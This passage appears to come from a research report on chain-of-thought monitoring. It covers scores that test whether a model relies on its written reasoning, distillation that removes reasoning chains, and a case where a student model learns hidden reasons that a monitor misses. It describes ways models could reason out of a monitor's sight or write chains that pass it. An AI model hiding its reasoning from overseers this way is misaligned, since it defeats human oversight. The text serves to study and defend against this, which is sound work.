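Liu and colleagues developed measures that detect whether a model relies on what it writes. They first record the probability the model gives its answer after its own chain, p. They then change the chain and record the new probability of the same answer, q:

score = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

One measure removes the chain of thought, another rewords it, and a third replaces it with an equally long chain from an unrelated task. If the answer depends on the chain's content, the replacement should make that answer much less likely. If the answer's probability falls from 0.9 with the original chain to 0.1 with the replacement, the score is 0.91. If the probability stays at 0.9, the score is zero, which suggests that the model did its reasoning outside the written chain.

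The researchers tested the measures on models they had deliberately trained to have each problem. To produce internalized reasoning, they paired questions and their correct answers with unrelated written reasoning. For example, a question about dates came with reasoning about islands on a grid. The measures distinguished these models from those that invented reasons afterward or wrote in code. This is good evidence that the measures can detect known problems, but problems that arise by accident may be less clear-cut.

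The formula also exaggerates small changes when a model is almost certain. A fall from 0.99 to 0.9 scores 0.83, nearly as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.1. A model with a high score might therefore still answer correctly without its chain. Liu and colleagues compare each model's scores with its scores from before the training that caused the problem, which is safer than relying on a single number.

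Tests that reword or replace a model's reasoning chain can't be used when the model writes nothing, so they are more useful while the model is still internalizing its reasoning. A developer could remove the chain at intervals during training and measure how much the answer still depends on it. As that dependence approaches zero, reading the chain becomes less informative, but the test doesn't show what the model does instead.

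### Reading the chains before training removes them

Distillation gives a monitor a chance to read the reasoning before it disappears. In principle, a monitor could have read every chain that Duan and colleagues' models wrote during training. The developer could then have dropped examples with harmful or foolish reasoning before the model learned to give the answers directly. As in amortization, the work of inspection would be spread over every later answer.

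This works only if the chains are informative, so developers should avoid training models to write chains that pass the monitor. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded chains while training several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Dropping bad examples could create a similar pressure if the student becomes the next teacher, as in the continuous loop Yu and colleagues suggest, because harmful reasoning that the monitor misses would survive each round.

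A more basic problem is that the student may compute something other than what its teacher wrote. Suppose a teacher decides on loan applications and considers only income and debt in its written reasoning. In the training examples, most of the people it rejects happen to live in the same two districts. A student trained on the answers alone could learn to reject people from those districts, and a monitor that had read all of the teacher's reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

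The loan example is invented, but Bai and colleagues' multiplication network and many of Tsilivis and colleagues' counter networks also departed from the written steps they had learned from. The connection between written reasoning and answers can be loose even in the training data, since Liu and colleagues' training examples paired correct answers with reasoning about a completely different task.

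Inspecting the teacher's written reasoning can therefore show that the training answers had acceptable reasons, but not that the student will use those reasons. To check the student, a monitor would have to test it on new cases where different reasons lead to different answers, such as a well-paid applicant from one of the two districts. It could also have the teacher reason in writing about the same cases and compare the answers. Asking the student to explain itself is less reliable, much as people who have practiced a mental task can no longer report all their steps.

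Neither Deng and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested whether reading the reasoning chains would have predicted how the student model later misbehaved. Until someone does, inspecting the chains during training is more useful for removing bad examples than for showing that a finished model is safe.

### Are direct answers worth the risk?

Direct answers are faster and use less computation, and many do no harm. Nobody needs to read a model's reasoning to check that 12 × 34 is 408, and a model that sorts messages by topic has few opportunities to do damage. Baherwani and colleagues expect companies to train models to do more unwritten reasoning because it reduces the cost of answering. Requiring written reasoning for every answer would waste computation, and the model might not use what it wrote.

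This reply is strongest when a model makes one easily checked decision and cannot act on it. It is weaker for an agent that takes many actions over several hours, because a monitor may need the reasoning to understand the purpose of an early step. An ability that is harmless in a message sorter could also be dangerous in a model with access to a company's computers.

Some proposals would track this ability rather than restrict it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants leading AI companies to publish how the difficulty of the tasks their models can do without a chain changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI promised to start reporting how well new models can control what they write in their chains. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues recommend that developers report such changes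 and design systems to preserve oversight. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), developers file reports on monitorability with the EU's AI Office under the EU's code of practice.

In Schulz's safety case, a model's ability to do dangerous things without a chain of thought would be a reason not to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki calls for widely mandated safety standards that developers must meet before scaling their models further, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until such standards exist.

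A general cap on unwritten reasoning would be hard to impose without also limiting progress, because OpenAI found that better pretraining improves both prediction and reasoning without a written chain of thought. The cap could instead apply only to dangerous tasks. Developers would test whether a model can do these tasks without writing out its reasoning, and if it can, they would add other safeguards or withhold the model. They could still train it to multiply or sort messages in one step, but they would have to check that this training didn't also enable it to do the dangerous tasks without written reasoning.
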